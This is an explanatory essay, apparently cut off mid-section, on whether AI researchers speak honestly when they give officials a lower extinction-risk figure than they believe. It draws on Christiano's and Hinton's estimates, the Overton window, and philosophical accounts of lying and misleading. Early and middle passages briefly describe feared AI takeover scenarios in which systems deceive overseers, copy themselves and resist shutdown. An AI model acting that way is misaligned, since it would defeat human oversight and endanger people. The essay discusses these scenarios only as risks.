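# Is it honest to state a lower AI risk estimate than you hold?

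## What softening a risk estimate means

Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) think it may well cause human extinction. When an official or a journalist asks about the risk, some of them give a lower figure than they believe, use a vaguer phrase, or describe a milder danger, because they expect their full estimate to sound absurd. Critics call this lying, while defenders call it ordinary tact or political realism.

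Softening a risk estimate means choosing a figure, wording, topic or silence that predictably makes the listener underestimate how worried the speaker is, whether or not the speaker intends this. The term covers both outright falsehood and simple reticence, so calling something softening doesn't settle whether it is dishonest.

### Credence and p(doom)

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0% to 100%. Someone with a credence of 30% is as confident in the claim as they would be of drawing a red ball at random from a bag where 30 of the 100 balls are red. Records of past cases can determine a credence about a common disease, but nobody has such records for human extinction, so a credence about it rests on a person's judgement of arguments. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in founding modern AI,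 as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". A person can still misreport a guess, for example by saying 10% when their guess is 30%.

P(doom) is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on rationalist forums, where people try to reason carefully in probabilities, and reached the newspapers in 2023. The main fears, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, are that people will use AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, and that autonomous systems will deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist shutdown. The worst case is AI that improves AI until nobody can control the result. Sceptics say these scenarios lack detail. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf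 of the AI Now Institute objects that nobody can test the claims, and Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also trained in microbiology, thinks an attempt to build an extinction-level virus would probably fail.

Two people can quote different values of p(doom) mainly because they define "doom" differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts any of three outcomes as enough: extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation, or irreversible disempowerment, in which people survive but have no meaningful say over what happens. The choice of definition can double the number. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. Both estimates appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the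 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If an official asked him about "the danger" without defining it, either figure would truthfully report something he believed.

People can change an estimate's deadline just as easily when they restate it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction at over 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but then restated the claim as extinction by 2030, and a summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed it to "this decade". Both versions shortened the period from ten years to about four.

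A single figure also leaves out what the speaker assumes about how everyone else will behave. According to a footnote on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the problem with p(doom) is that one person's may be high because they think the world cannot prevent catastrophe, and another's because they think the world could prevent it but won't. An official deciding whether to act needs to know which of these the speaker believes.

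Estimates vary enormously, and differing definitions can't explain all of the variation. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, a leading computing prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, put the risk below 0.01% in 2024. Bengio said around 20% in 2023. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said over 80% that same year, up from about 20% two years earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is above 95%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011 and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. Less famous researchers also disagree widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from a December 2024 survey. So a credence of 30% is fairly high for the field but not eccentric, and it is well below the estimates of several people whom officials have heard of.

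### The Overton window

The usual political argument for softening relies on what is now called the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in politics without being dismissed as extreme. Joseph Overton, senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s. According to the center, prospective donors had been asking him why they should fund a body with no power to pass laws when they could give to politicians who had it. Overton replied that politicians have less freedom than they seem to, because they can safely back only policies that the public already regards as legitimate.

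Overton's colleagues illustrate the Overton window with schooling. At one end of the scale the federal government runs every school, and at the other no government has any role in education. Hardly any American politician backs either extreme, and current debates are about options in between, such as vouchers, charter schools and home-schooling. The window can move over time. For example, Prohibition was once federal law, and virtually nobody in office now proposes to bring it back. According to the Mackinac Center, politicians seldom move the window themselves and mostly follow slow changes in what society believes.

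A risk figure matters here because of the policy it implies. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field of AI at once. An official who hears "30%" may draw the same inference, decide that the speaker wants something none of his colleagues would vote for, and stop listening. A campaigner who only wants a licensing rule or compulsory safety tests therefore has a reason to name a smaller number. She may also think "10%" would be alarming enough to get the rule passed, since, as Axios points out, almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

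The strength of this reason depends on the date. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and lawmakers were asking openly about extinction. People might by then have called a meeting specifically to discuss a high risk estimate that would have ended the conversation some years earlier.

A more personal motive for softening an estimate is the fear of looking weird or making one's community look weird. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling this fear while answering a 2020 survey of researchers who work on AI safety and the long-term future. They were uneasy about giving 65% to outcomes that well-regarded colleagues would probably put at 10%. They gave their true figures anyway, but they recalled the survey being anonymous, and its audience was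 very friendly. The temptation to soften an estimate is presumably stronger in front of a minister or a television camera.

It is hard to know how often people soften their risk estimates. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Coxon had worked at two of the companies, but in this remark he names no executive and gives no private estimate to compare with a public one.

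### The 30% researcher and the 2% official

In a hypothetical case, a researcher has a credence of 30% that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, and she would use that number in her own decisions. An official who has read a little about the subject, and whose own credence is 2%, asks her how great the danger is. They mean the same thing by "the danger", and he wants to know what she thinks. She can give him the plain answer or one of six softened ones.

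| Kind of answer | What she says | What he is likely to conclude about her view |
|---|---|---|
| False figure | "About 10%." | She thinks it is 10%. |
| True lower bound | "At least 5%." | She thinks it is 5%, or not much more. |
| Vague phrase | "It's a serious risk." | Almost anything, including his own 2%. |
| Other people's figure | "Surveys say about 10%." | She roughly agrees with the surveys. |
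| Substitute topic | "AI could help terrorists make weapons." | Terrorism is what worries her most. |
| Declining to answer | "I'd rather not give a number." | She has no firm view, or not an alarming one. |
| Plain answer | "30%." | She thinks it is 30%. |

Only giving a false figure requires the speaker to say something she believes is untrue. If she puts the risk at 30%, she can truthfully say "at least 5%", but the listener will think her estimate is lower than it is. This happens through implicature, which is what a sentence conveys beyond its literal content. People who give a lower bound normally give the highest one they are sure of, and he will assume she has done the same. If she uses a vague phrase such as "a serious risk", he has to supply the number himself. A 2% chance of everyone dying is a serious risk by any ordinary standard, so a listener who holds that estimate can agree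 with her without changing his mind.

The survey answer is accurate, since the median in the December 2024 survey was 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same survey, gives the mean as 18.3%, so even a speaker who only quotes other people can choose between a lower and a higher figure. The remark about terrorists is also true, and she may care a good deal about them, but it doesn't answer his question.

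Declining to give an estimate is the hardest to classify, because many people who decline are not hiding anything. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about extinction, one group replied that too little is known for any estimate. For them, "I'd rather not give a number" is a straightforward answer. The researcher in the example does have a number, and her refusal softens it only if the official will predictably take it as a sign that she is less worried. An official who has just seen a week of alarming headlines might instead take it as a sign that she is more worried.

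### Whether it is honest and whether it works

A little arithmetic shows why a well-meaning person might still choose the false figure. Suppose the official forms his new estimate by averaging his old one with the figure he hears, and gives the researcher's figure a weight *w* that reflects how far he trusts her:

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × 2% + *w* × (stated figure)

If he trusts her as much as himself, *w* is one half, "10%" takes him to 6%, and "30%" takes him to 16%. But suppose "30%" makes her sound like a crank, and *w* falls to one tenth. Then the plain answer takes him only to 4.8%, less than the 6% he would reach with the false one. "30%" is 28 points above his starting estimate and "10%" is 8 points above it, so the plain answer moves him further unless it cuts his trust to below 8/28, or about 29%, of what it would otherwise have been. Real officials don't average in this way,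 and we would need evidence to know whether bluntness reduces trust that much. But the calculation shows how large the loss of trust must be before softening moves him further, even on its defenders' own terms.

When the official hears "10%" and raises his own estimate to 6%, he moves closer to what the researcher regards as the truth about AI, but he is wrong about what she thinks. Defenders of softening tend to point to his improved view of AI, and critics to his mistake about her view.

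The honesty of her answer therefore depends on what she asserts and what she means him to believe, not on whether it gets him to act as she hopes. She could misjudge his reaction whether her motives were good or bad. The Mackinac Center makes the same distinction in its guide to the Overton window. It says that lies can shift the window, but that spreading misleading information on purpose is "obviously wrong". It also suggests, without giving evidence, that a huge but mistaken underestimate of the cost of Medicare, the American health programme for the elderly, probably helped to create the programme in the 1960s. The example illustrates how a wrong number can move policy whether or not anyone lied.

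Whether an approach works also depends on what it is meant to achieve. The researcher's remark about terrorists might win her a good law on biological weapons while the official still puts the risk of extinction at 2%. The remark would then have worked if she wanted the law, but failed completely if she wanted him to understand the danger as she sees it.

People can also shade an estimate upwards. A researcher who holds 2% and wants funding or attention could say "30%", or quote only her most frightened colleague. She could also say truthfully that she "can't rule out 30%", just as someone with a higher estimate can truthfully say "at least 5%". The same tests apply to the researcher who exaggerates. Axios reports that in September 2026 some people took Hubinger's remark for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Axios also notes that Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's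 chief executive had already given odds between 10% and 25%. Those earlier estimates make it less likely that the claim was invented for the share sale, but they don't show whether any of the three believes his number.

Shendruk makes a different complaint, that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific and gives a wild claim unearned authority. This complaint also applies when the researcher states her real estimate. If she says "30%" and lets the official suppose that it came from a model or a body of data, she has reported her credence truthfully but left him with a false idea of its basis. She can fix that by adding that the number is her own judgement and that other people who know the field would say 1% or 80%.

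## Which number is the speaker's own estimate

The researcher with a credence of 30% is a simplified case, since she has one number and acts on it. Most real speakers have several numbers, because "the risk from AI" covers several questions, and a person can answer each one either from her own reading of the arguments or after adjusting for what other informed people think. A critic has to know which of these numbers is the speaker's own estimate before accusing her of understating it.

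### One person, several questions

In 2023, Paul Christiano wrote a list of probabilities that included 20% for the death of most humans and 46% for an irreversibly messed-up future. He wrote it because people kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome, and the answer depended on which version of the question they meant.

*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks down the list. Christiano gave 22% to an AI takeover, with 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those systems build. He assigned 11 points of the 20% chance of mass death to takeover, leaving 9 for other causes, such as a more destructive kind of war. Takeover and these other deaths total 31%. The remaining 15 points of his 46% are for futures that people ruin in some other way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia.

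Christiano's 22% estimate assumes realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. When a commenter pressed him on this, he said that if nobody made any such effort, he would put the chance of a takeover by human-built systems at about 50%, more than triple his unconditional 15%. He also doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent situation, since he couldn't cleanly separate regulation from what companies would do voluntarily.

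The press mostly left these distinctions out. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* reported Christiano's podcast estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. Other coverage that spring gave his estimate as 50%. The two figures answered different questions, but a reader who saw both might reasonably have suspected him of changing his estimate to suit his audience.

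In September 2026 he gave new figures, putting the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Inc. Russia (2026). In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety in Toronto. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises him as saying there that a takeover would be something like a coin flip if humanity built AI as fast and as easily as it could, and that the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policy. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026) reports that in the same lectures he gave a chance of perhaps 20% that, within a year, misalignment (AI systems having goals their makers didn't intend) will stop his listeners from living normal lives.

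| What Christiano estimated | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human-built AI takes over | 2023 | 15% |
| The same, if nobody tries to prevent it | 2023 | about 50% |
| Any AI takeover | 2023 | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 2023 | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 2023 | 46% |
| Catastrophic loss of control within one year | September 2026 | 4% |
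| Catastrophic loss of control within three years | September 2026 | 15% |
| AI takeover, if humanity builds AI as fast and easily as it can | November 2026 | about 50% |
| Misalignment ends normal life within one year | November 2026 | perhaps 20% |

Christiano's 4% and 20%, given two months apart, are estimates of different risks. The 20% covers death, enslavement and the collateral damage from AI systems going wrong, which is much broader than the catastrophic loss of control covered by the 4%. He may also have become more worried. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him calling October's surge of AI results in mathematics "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. We can't tell from the two figures how much of the difference comes from greater worry and how much from the broader wording. He answered only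 one question in similar terms in both years, about what happens if humanity takes little or no care, and he said about 50% each time.

Each of these figures accurately reports something Christiano believed. But if an official asks about the chance of losing control of AI at all, and a speaker with these views answers "4%" without adding "within a year", she has understated her estimate without changing what she believes. She can avoid this mistake by stating the event, the deadline and the assumption about policy in the same sentence as the number.

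The wording of the question doesn't explain all the variation, though. Christiano also warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new, and he told readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". A speaker whose sincere answer varies that much could always choose to give it on a day when it was low, and nobody else would be able to tell.

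### Personal impressions and all-things-considered estimates

A person can have two answers to the same question. A doctor might look at a scan and put the chance of a tumour at 50%, then learn that several equally experienced colleagues looked at the same scan and put it at 10%. The scan may look no different to her, but if she had to bet, she would probably now put the chance below 50%.

Her 50% is a personal impression, based on her own reading of the evidence. The lower figure is her all-things-considered estimate, the credence she holds after giving weight to what the others think. She can report either sincerely as long as the listener knows which one it is.

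Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known example in AI. In June 2024 he took questions at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. He said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, and added, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He gave 10 to 20% as the plausible figure, taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

Some people read Hinton charitably, taking 50% as his personal impression and 10 to 20% as what he believes after listening to his colleagues. On that reading, he is reporting his real credence when he tells an interviewer "10 to 20%". Others take "I actually think" literally, and conclude that he believes the risk is above 50% but gives the public a lower number that he regards as more respectable. His own explanation favours the charitable reading. He said he held the number back because other people disagree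 with it, and disagreement among informed people is evidence about the risk. If he had said that nobody would take him seriously, his reason would have been about how people would receive him. However, he was answering questions live, and people don't usually say "I actually think" about a number they have abandoned.

Most of the public has heard only one of Hinton's two estimates. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the "more than 50 percent", labels it his personal estimate, and omits the 10 to 20%. News reports tend to give only the lower range. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that Hinton gave 10 to 20% in September 2026 and called it more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate. A campaigner can therefore quote the higher figure alone and make him sound more worried than his recommended figure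 implies, and someone who knows only the lower range will not learn that his own assessment of the arguments gave a much higher number.

In October 2026, Hinton told the Guardian that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk", as Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* reports. Giving 10% serves that purpose as well as giving 50%. But an official deciding between a safety test and a ban may treat the two figures very differently, and would want to know which one Hinton believes.

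### Averaging 50% with 10%

How far should a person move her estimate when people whose judgement she respects disagree with it? If her own impression is 50% and theirs is 10%, the simple average is 30%.

Many forecasters prefer to average log-odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Taking the natural logarithm gives 0 and about −2.20. If *s* is the weight she gives to her own impression, then:

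pooled log-odds = *s* × (her log-odds) + (1 − *s*) × (the others' log-odds)

With equal weights, *s* is one half and the pooled log-odds are −1.10, which is odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. If she gives herself one third of the weight, the pooled log-odds are −1.46, or about 19%.

Logarithms are useful here because a plain average barely changes when one estimate falls from 1% to 0.01%, a hundredfold drop. Someone whose estimate is 50% and who averages it with Yann LeCun's, taken as 0.01%, gets about 25% with a plain average and about 1% by averaging log-odds.

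Hinton has published no weights and presumably made no formal calculation, but this arithmetic roughly produces his range. Starting from 50%, with others at 10%, he would reach 20% by giving his own impression a bit over a third of the weight. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, and weighting that equally with his 50% gives 19%. A modest person with his personal impression could therefore naturally end up at 10 to 20%. Someone who wanted to sound reasonable could also choose that range, so we can't tell from the number alone which of the two he is.

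### Whether to adjust at all

Philosophers usually introduce the case for adjusting an estimate when others disagree with David Christensen's example of a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. It would be strange for either to stay as confident as before, because someone equally reliable got a different answer. Conciliationists think both friends should move towards each other's answer. Their opponents, who defend steadfast views, reply that one friend may have added up correctly, and that correct reasoning doesn't become worse because someone else made a mistake.

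Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended a strong form of conciliation in 2017 under the name epistemic modesty. On his view, a person should treat her own impression as roughly one opinion among those of everyone equally well placed to judge. To give it extra weight, she needs a reason other than finding her own side's arguments convincing, since the other side finds theirs convincing too. Hinton can't cite his credentials as that reason, because his fellow Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, have both given figures well below 50%. Lewis proposed that people keep a credence "by my lights" separate from their credence all things considered, so that they can still discuss the first while acting on the second.

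Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior probabilities can't have common knowledge that they disagree. If two people discuss a question fully and still disagree, at least one of them has fallen short of the ideal, and modesty requires each to take seriously the possibility that it is them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this as a general rule. In Aumann's theorem, he points out, the reasoners don't try to agree; they agree because each follows the evidence as well as they can. Someone who moves towards the majority out of modesty is doing something else, and may discard what she knows about her own reliability. He also asks where the deference should stop. Most people believe in God, so a consistently modest atheist ought to move a long way towards theism. If the atheist replies that only scientists' opinions count on this question, a believer can reply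 that only priests' opinions do, and choosing which group to defer to takes one's own judgement.

Yudkowsky does defer in particular cases. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs. He wanted a carefully written script, and she wanted to find volunteers and improvise. He spent about two months on the script, and it failed badly when an experienced organiser tried it. Salamon had still disagreed after hearing all his reasons, and he concluded that in such cases he should hesitate to favour his own judgment over hers. He is similarly hesitant with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but not with people in general.

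Every crank believes he knows better. Yudkowsky replies that no rule can stop a crank from misusing it, which seems right but doesn't help anyone find out whether they are one. Nobody has a record of correct predictions about extinction from AI, so some movement towards well-informed colleagues looks hard to avoid. Yudkowsky's point about choosing whose estimates to adjust towards is harder to answer, and it matters more for honesty. Someone at 50% will move down if she consults AI researchers in general and up if she consults only Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, and either way she can say she has adjusted for others' views.

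### Which figure the official is owed

When an official asks an expert how great the danger is, he normally wants the number she would act on, which is her all-things-considered estimate. If she has sincerely adjusted her estimate from 50% to 20%, she isn't softening her view by telling him 20%, because that is how worried she is.

An official who plans to average experts' opinions himself, however, needs their unadjusted impressions, because otherwise he counts the same opinions twice. Suppose he asks two experts whose personal impressions are 50% and 10%, but who have already talked to each other and each adjusted to 25%. He hears "25%" twice and concludes that they agree, although their own impressions differ by a factor of five. Surveys have the same problem on a larger scale.

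An expert can avoid most of this problem by giving both figures. She could say: "From the arguments alone, I'd estimate 50%. People I respect are nearer 10%, so I'd act on about 25%." Her listener can then use whichever figure he needs. Some interviews will lose part of this answer, as the treatment of Hinton's remark shows, and an official in a hurry may remember only the number he finds most comfortable. If there is room for just one figure, the expert should give the one she acts on and say that she has adjusted it.

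None of this helps if the speaker is only pretending to adjust for other people's views. Such an adjustment sounds respectable, so a speaker who believes the risk is 50% and wants to be invited back could use it to justify almost any lower figure. The best check is how she acts. If she says 20% in public but chooses her job, makes her personal plans and advises her friends as though the risk were 50%, then 20% isn't her own estimate, even if she can show a calculation for it.

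It also helps to check whether the speaker ever adjusts her estimate upward. If she defers to others because their opinions are evidence, she should raise her estimate after a week with colleagues who are more frightened than she is. If her adjusted figure is high among worried researchers and low among sceptical officials, she is adjusting to the audience. Including the official's own 2% would be particularly bad, because he hasn't studied the question and his opinion tells her little about AI. She would also be reporting his own view back to him with her authority attached.

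Hinton passes some of these tests. He gave both figures and his reason for preferring the lower one on camera, which someone hiding a belief would be unlikely to do. His range was the same in September 2026 as in June 2024, even though he said in the later interview that AI agents had just become powerful enough to break into other systems. The range takes in the opinions of people he consults, so it may have stayed the same because they hadn't changed their minds much.

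### Whether any number feigns expertise

In September 2026, after Evan Hubinger gave his figure of over 10%, several writers objected to presenting any such figure to the public as an estimate. In their view, it therefore hardly matters which of the speaker's figures is the real one.

*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that a probability from the head of alignment science at an AI company implies expertise and evidence, and that neither exists. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID had earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, but people who forecast extinction from AI have nothing similar. Gold accepts that technical people can usefully put numbers on uncertain beliefs among themselves, but he objects that most of the public, including journalists, will mistake "10%" for a measurement. He recommends a post by the software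 engineer Bryan Cantrill, which argues that it is irresponsible for technologists to spread fear in this way.

Shendruk calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign", and her version of the objection also applies to the adjusted estimates. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and forecasters about threats to humanity. Individual answers on extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group, and the highest group median was 4.75%. Shendruk thinks combining such answers only turns many baseless numbers into one. If she is right, Hinton did not improve his estimate when he averaged his own hunch with other people's and moved from 50% to 10 or 20%.

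Averaging helps when each guess contains some information and people make different mistakes. So the dispute is about whether researchers' hunches about extinction contain any information, and nobody can check that by scoring past predictions, as one can with weather forecasts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same complaint about Hinton in October 2026. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). But Huang had himself put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0%, which also has no data behind it and expresses more certainty than Hinton's estimate.

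Hinton largely agrees with his critics about the evidence. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that assuming a risk as low as 1% would be very foolish, but also that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Christiano went further in 2023, saying that only one of his guesses, the 15% for a takeover by human-built systems, had much to do with his day job, and advising readers not to defer even to that one. It would be hard to accuse either man of claiming to have measured the risk. The objection is stronger against a headline that gives "10%" without such caveats.

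Gold's alternative is to explain how things could go wrong and leave the number out. An explanation can be more informative than a percentage, but it leaves out how likely the speaker thinks the story is, and the official will eventually ask. She then has to answer in words, which make the uncertainty harder to see.

In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton to put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed, said it was somewhere between 0 and 100%, and settled on "not inconceivable". News articles repeated the phrase within days, often without the context. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* (2023) reproduces the whole exchange and leaves open whether Hinton put the risk above 1% or above 10%. Fifteen months later Hinton said his own estimate was more than 50%. He may have become much more worried in between, but "not inconceivable" would also have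 been true if his estimate had already been that high.

Christiano's recent statements have the same problem on a smaller scale. In September 2026, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. BetaKit reports that in a November lecture he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" over the same period. His estimate may have gone up, or he may consider 15% a high risk, which would be fair for an event of that kind. But someone who heard only the lecture could easily have thought he meant that a takeover was more likely than not.

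## When a softened answer is a lie, when it misleads and when it only withholds

In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a post accusing people in AI safety of lying to the public. They had talked to many people who privately wanted the world to stop building artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most of what humans can). These people thought a stop was politically impossible, so in public they called for something milder and took care not to say anything false. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things, is lying", whatever the speaker intends and however it feels.

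Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to tie the training of stronger AI to specific safety measures. They said that people who privately favoured a stop praised these policies much more loudly than they mentioned the stop. Others then told them that most people in AI safety disagreed with them. We have only Leahy and Alfour's word for what people said in private. They singled out Paul Christiano for "the loudest silence", but a commenter pointed out that Christiano had just published his views on a pause on the same forum. He thought a global, well-enforced pause would reduce the risk significantly if the world united around it, but that this seemed unlikely for now.

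### The dispute over the word "lie"

A commenter named Daniel, whose reply another reader called "by far the most upvoted", agreed that hiding beliefs in this way is misleading and perhaps dishonest, but said people don't ordinarily call it a lie. He thought Leahy and Alfour had redefined the word so that anyone who disagreed with them had to begin by defending a "loaded concept". He thought the post would have been much better if it had said "mislead". He also saw nothing dishonest in merely campaigning for a second-best policy.

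Alfour kept the word and later defined lying as communicating anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This covers omissions and misdirection as well as false statements. He allowed that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is, and that people can lie by accident because it is hard to know how others will take their words. One critic had argued that courts ask witnesses for "the whole truth" because a plain promise to tell the truth doesn't cover omissions. Alfour called this the worst objection of its kind that he had received.

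Other readers asked who has to be able to predict the false belief. If the speaker has to, nobody can lie by accident. If the listener can, he will discount what he hears and won't end up more wrong. The definition also seems to cover much ordinary reticence, such as keeping one's political opinions from an employer. Alfour makes an exception for private life, but he still counts such cases as lies and says only that they are acceptable.

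Alfour wants to use the word "lie" to warn people about speakers who will leave them with worse beliefs, and he thinks such speakers should face social penalties. Daniel wants to use it to describe what the speaker did. Daniel's usage seems more helpful to an official who learns that a researcher "lied" to him about the risk from AI. If the word has its ordinary meaning, he knows that he should disregard the number she gave him, but in Alfour's sense the number might be accurate and she might have left out something else.

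Disagreement can also be mistaken for concealment. Another commenter suggested that many people had never said AGI progress should stop because they didn't believe it should. If so, they weren't hiding their views.

A third commenter called the May 2023 testimony of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to the United States Senate a lie of omission. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. When they asked again, Altman said he feared causing "significant harm to the world".

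The first answer is weak evidence of dishonesty, since Blumenthal had raised jobs himself and had just read the remark about extinction aloud. The second is more troubling because it is a vague reply to a direct question. But the commenter only inferred that Altman's worst fear was still extinction. We don't know what Altman believed in 2023, so we can't say how much he left out.

### What philosophers count as lying

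According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), no definition of lying is universally accepted. Under the traditional definition, a speaker lies if she makes a statement to another person, believes the statement is false, and intends that person to believe it.

Whether someone has lied depends on what they believe, not on the facts. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his captors by telling them that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner has still lied. Similarly, a researcher who puts the risk from AI at 30% but says she puts it at 10% has lied, even if 10% later turns out to be the better estimate.

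A lie requires a statement, so strictly speaking there are no lies of omission. A person can lie by staying silent only when silence has an agreed meaning. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror kept quiet and didn't raise his hand when questioned. The court treated his silence as a "no" and found him guilty of perjury.

Some writers define lying more broadly. Sissela Bok defined a lie as any intentionally deceptive message that somebody states, which includes true statements meant to deceive. The psychologist Paul Ekman also included withholding information in order to deceive. Leahy and Alfour's broad use of the word therefore has some academic precedent, but Bok and Ekman both require an intention to deceive, which Leahy and Alfour explicitly don't.

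Other philosophers think a lie requires a false statement but not an intention to be believed. Thomas Carson gives the example of a student who cheated but tells a dean that he didn't. The student knows that the dean won't believe him but punishes only students who confess. Carson calls this a lie because the student guarantees the truth of something he believes to be false. So it is safer to say that lying means asserting what one believes to be false, *usually* in order to be believed.

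A researcher who softens her risk estimate is counting on the official to take it at face value. This makes softening different from a polite untruth, to which people who regard it as ordinary tact could compare it. When a servant tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home", the visitor understands that she doesn't want to see him. On the traditional definition the servant isn't lying, because he is speaking in a code that both of them know. No such code exists for AI risk estimates. If every official knew that AI researchers divide their estimates by three, an official who heard "about 10%" would understand "30%" and wouldn't be deceived.

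### True statements that mislead

Misleading someone means deliberately causing a false belief without saying anything one believes is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend John asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before.

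The philosopher H. P. Grice explained that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them, which includes saying only what she believes and giving as much relevant information as they need. John asked about meetings, so he assumes that Valentino's illness is relevant to his question and concludes that the speaker and Valentino haven't met. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature.

"At least 5%" misleads in the same way, because the official assumes that a cooperative speaker would have given a higher bound if she could. This implicature isn't part of the literal meaning, because the speaker can cancel it without contradicting herself. She could say "At least 5%, and in fact I think it's about 30%", though it would sound odd. But she would contradict herself if she said "About 10%, and in fact I think it's about 30%" and gave both numbers as her own estimate of the same thing.

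Leahy and Alfour use a lower bound themselves. They wanted organisations to announce that unless AGI progress stops, there is "more than a 10% chance we will all die". Someone with a credence of 60% could sign this truthfully, but readers would probably think she was less worried than she is. Presumably they chose the figure so that people with different estimates could agree on it, and a reader who knows this won't make that mistake. But a signatory who expected readers to underestimate her worry would be lying by Leahy and Alfour's own definition.

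The linguist Jörg Meibauer goes further than most and counts deliberately implying something false as lying. Experiments also suggest that ordinary people distinguish lying from misleading less sharply than philosophers do.

### Whether misleading is better than lying

In a standard example, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he has since been killed. The doctor could say "He's fine", which is a lie, or "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", which is true. Many people feel that the true sentence is better, although she dies with the same false belief either way.

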